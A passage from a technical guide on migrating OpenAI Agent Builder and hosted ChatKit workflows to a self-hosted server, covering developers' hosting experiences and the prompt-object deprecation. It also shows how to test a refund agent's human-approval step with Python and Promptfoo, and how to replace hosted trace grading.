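- a database for conversations
- file storage, if users can upload files

OpenAI's sample code is a useful start but leaves out several things a live service needs. It keeps conversations in memory, so they disappear when the server restarts. It gives the agent only the latest 20 items of a conversation, so in a long chat an order number from the beginning could be missing from what the agent receives. The sample endpoint also doesn't pass along the user's identity. A company that copied it without adding access checks could let one customer open another's conversation.

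The sample doesn't handle paused runs either. For the refund workflow, the server would have to save the paused state, show the employee a card with Approve and Decline buttons, and resume the run after the employee clicks one. ChatKit provides the cards and buttons, but the team has to connect them to the SDK.

### What developers ran into

In a forum thread about Agent Builder, also titled *Deprecation notice*, a developer who used hosted ChatKit for several clients was angry that the product was so short-lived. The developer wrote that running the backend independently would make it "economically unviable". Another developer replied that one server could handle every client, with each client's instructions and tools stored as data, so the first developer wouldn't have to repeat the work for each one.

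The first developer then built a server and hosted it with IBM, the cheapest option they could find. When idle, the server took 30 seconds to start up, a delay known as a cold start. The developer cut this to just under 20 seconds, which was still too long for a chat. Keeping the server running constantly would have cost $15 to $30 a month. That is not much for a business with paying clients, so most of the expense was probably the developer's time.

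Another developer ran a ChatKit server on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that starts programs on demand, and sent it 20 requests at once on June 23. All 20 caused cold starts, which took 2.5 to 3.4 seconds. Including network time, callers waited 2.8 to 3.7 seconds. These were health checks, which only test whether the server is running, so a customer would also have to wait for the model to answer. The IBM developer planned to switch to Lambda anyway. The two figures come from different setups, and the IBM one was reported with few details, so they don't show that Lambda is generally six times faster.

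The Lambda developer still found Agent Builder much easier and missed it. They also found that version 0.2.1 of `openai-guardrails`, OpenAI's Python package for guardrails, didn't install cleanly on Python 3.14. Anyone who gets the same error can try an older Python version or check for a newer package release.

Some developers worried more about their reputation than about the technical work. In the prompt-object thread, *Deprecation notice*, one asked how to keep clients' trust when work the clients had paid for would be deleted within a year, and planned to find another AI provider. Another developer in the thread had warned that switching providers could take more work than migrating, because it would mean learning a new SDK and adjusting every prompt for a different model.

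### The prompt-object trap

OpenAI had scheduled prompt objects to end on November 30, the same day as Agent Builder, so developers who moved their agents' instructions from one to the other over the summer have to migrate twice. Prompt objects may have seemed like a good place for the instructions because they were on the same OpenAI platform and developers could edit them without releasing new code. In the Agent Builder thread, a developer warned others about the second migration and advised keeping instructions in their own code or database.

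An agent built with the Agents SDK can use a stored prompt, so a team may easily miss that the agent's instructions are still on OpenAI's platform when its code is in the company's repository. Searching the rebuilt agent for `pmpt_` will find any stored prompts, and the team should copy their text into its own code while the text is still available. If OpenAI no longer returns the text, the best places to look are old traces, code history and application logs.

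### Testing the rebuilt agent

OpenAI advises running the same cases through the new agent. The team should check which tools the agent called, what data it passed to them, and whether anything still happened after someone rejected an action. Each row of the refund table can become a test.

The test most worth writing first is for a declined refund. This one counts the refunds in a test copy of the shop's system before and after:

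```python
import shop
from agents import Runner
from refunds import agent

async def test_declined_refund():
    before = await shop.count_refunds(1182)
    result = await Runner.run(agent, "Order 1182 arrived broken. Please refund $40.")
    assert [r.name for r in result.interruptions] == ["issue_refund"]

    state = result.to_state()
    state.reject(result.interruptions[0])
    result = await Runner.run(agent, state)

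    assert not result.interruptions
    assert await shop.count_refunds(1182) == before
```

The first `assert` checks that the agent reached the approval step, because an agent that did nothing wouldn't issue a refund either. The second catches an agent that asks again after the employee has declined. Someone should also read the reply to the customer, in case it promises the declined refund.

For the other cases, Promptfoo can compare the agent's steps with what the team expects. These assertions check an approved refund:

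```yaml
assert:
  - type: trajectory:tool-sequence
    value:
      mode: exact
      steps:
        - look_up_order
        - issue_refund
  - type: trajectory:tool-args-match
    value:
      name: issue_refund
      args:
        order_id: 1182
        amount: 40
```

The `exact` mode fails an agent that calls the refund tool twice. It also fails an agent that harmlessly looks up the order twice, so a team that gets many failures from repeated lookups may prefer to limit only the number of refund calls.

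The setup depends on the agent's language. Promptfoo's *OpenAI Agents* covers TypeScript agents, which Promptfoo can run directly, but an approval step that pauses and resumes needs a small wrapper program. Promptfoo's *Evaluate OpenAI Agents (Python SDK)* uses a wrapper for every test. In both cases, the wrapper can read a variable such as `decision: reject` from the test case and use it to answer the approval request. Without the wrapper, a TypeScript agent should stop at the approval request, and a test that checks only that no refund occurred would pass without testing how the agent handles a rejection.

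**Promptfoo runs an agent's tools for real by default.** Running ten approved refund cases five times each could issue 50 refunds if the agent is connected to the live system. For TypeScript agents, `executeTools: mock` replaces the tools with prepared answers. In mock mode, Promptfoo stops with an error if the agent uses an MCP server, so an agent that still reaches the shop through MCP needs a test copy of the shop's system.

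Passing each case once isn't enough for an agent that moves money, so the repeated runs and paired comparisons used to check graders are useful here too.

### Replacing trace grading

Developers used OpenAI's hosted trace grading by opening a workflow's traces on the dashboard, creating a grader, and selecting **Grade all** to apply it to many traces. That button led to the evaluation dashboard, which was part of Evals. OpenAI didn't mention the trace logs in its shutdown notice, so developers may still be able to read individual traces from SDK agents on its platform, but they need another tool to grade them.

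Promptfoo is the closest replacement for running tests before a release. It records each test's trace on the team's own machine, and assertions like the two above can check the steps in it. For questions without a fixed answer, `trajectory:goal-success` uses a model to judge whether the agent completed its task. It is the closest equivalent to a hosted model grader on a trace, and the team should check it against human labels in the same way.

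Promptfoo's *Tracing* has a setting that matters for release gates. If Promptfoo can't start the program that receives traces, it normally continues without them. A check that the agent never called a certain tool might then pass because there was no record of any calls. This configuration stops the eval instead:

```yaml
tracing:
  enabled: true
  failOnReceiverStartFailure: true
  otlp:
    http: {}
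  storage:
    type: sqlite
    retentionDays: 30
```

The `storage` lines delete traces after 30 days. Without them, Promptfoo keeps traces indefinitely, and they may contain customers' names and order numbers.

Promptfoo doesn't fully replace trace grading for real conversations. Hosted trace grading could score traces from everyday use, so a team might discover that its agent had been looking up the wrong orders. Promptfoo can fetch traces from services such as Langfuse, but it looks for those created by its own test requests. A team that graded real conversations should send its agent's traces to a service like Langfuse and score them there. When the team finds a mistake, it can add that conversation to its Promptfoo tests to check whether the next version of the agent handles it correctly.
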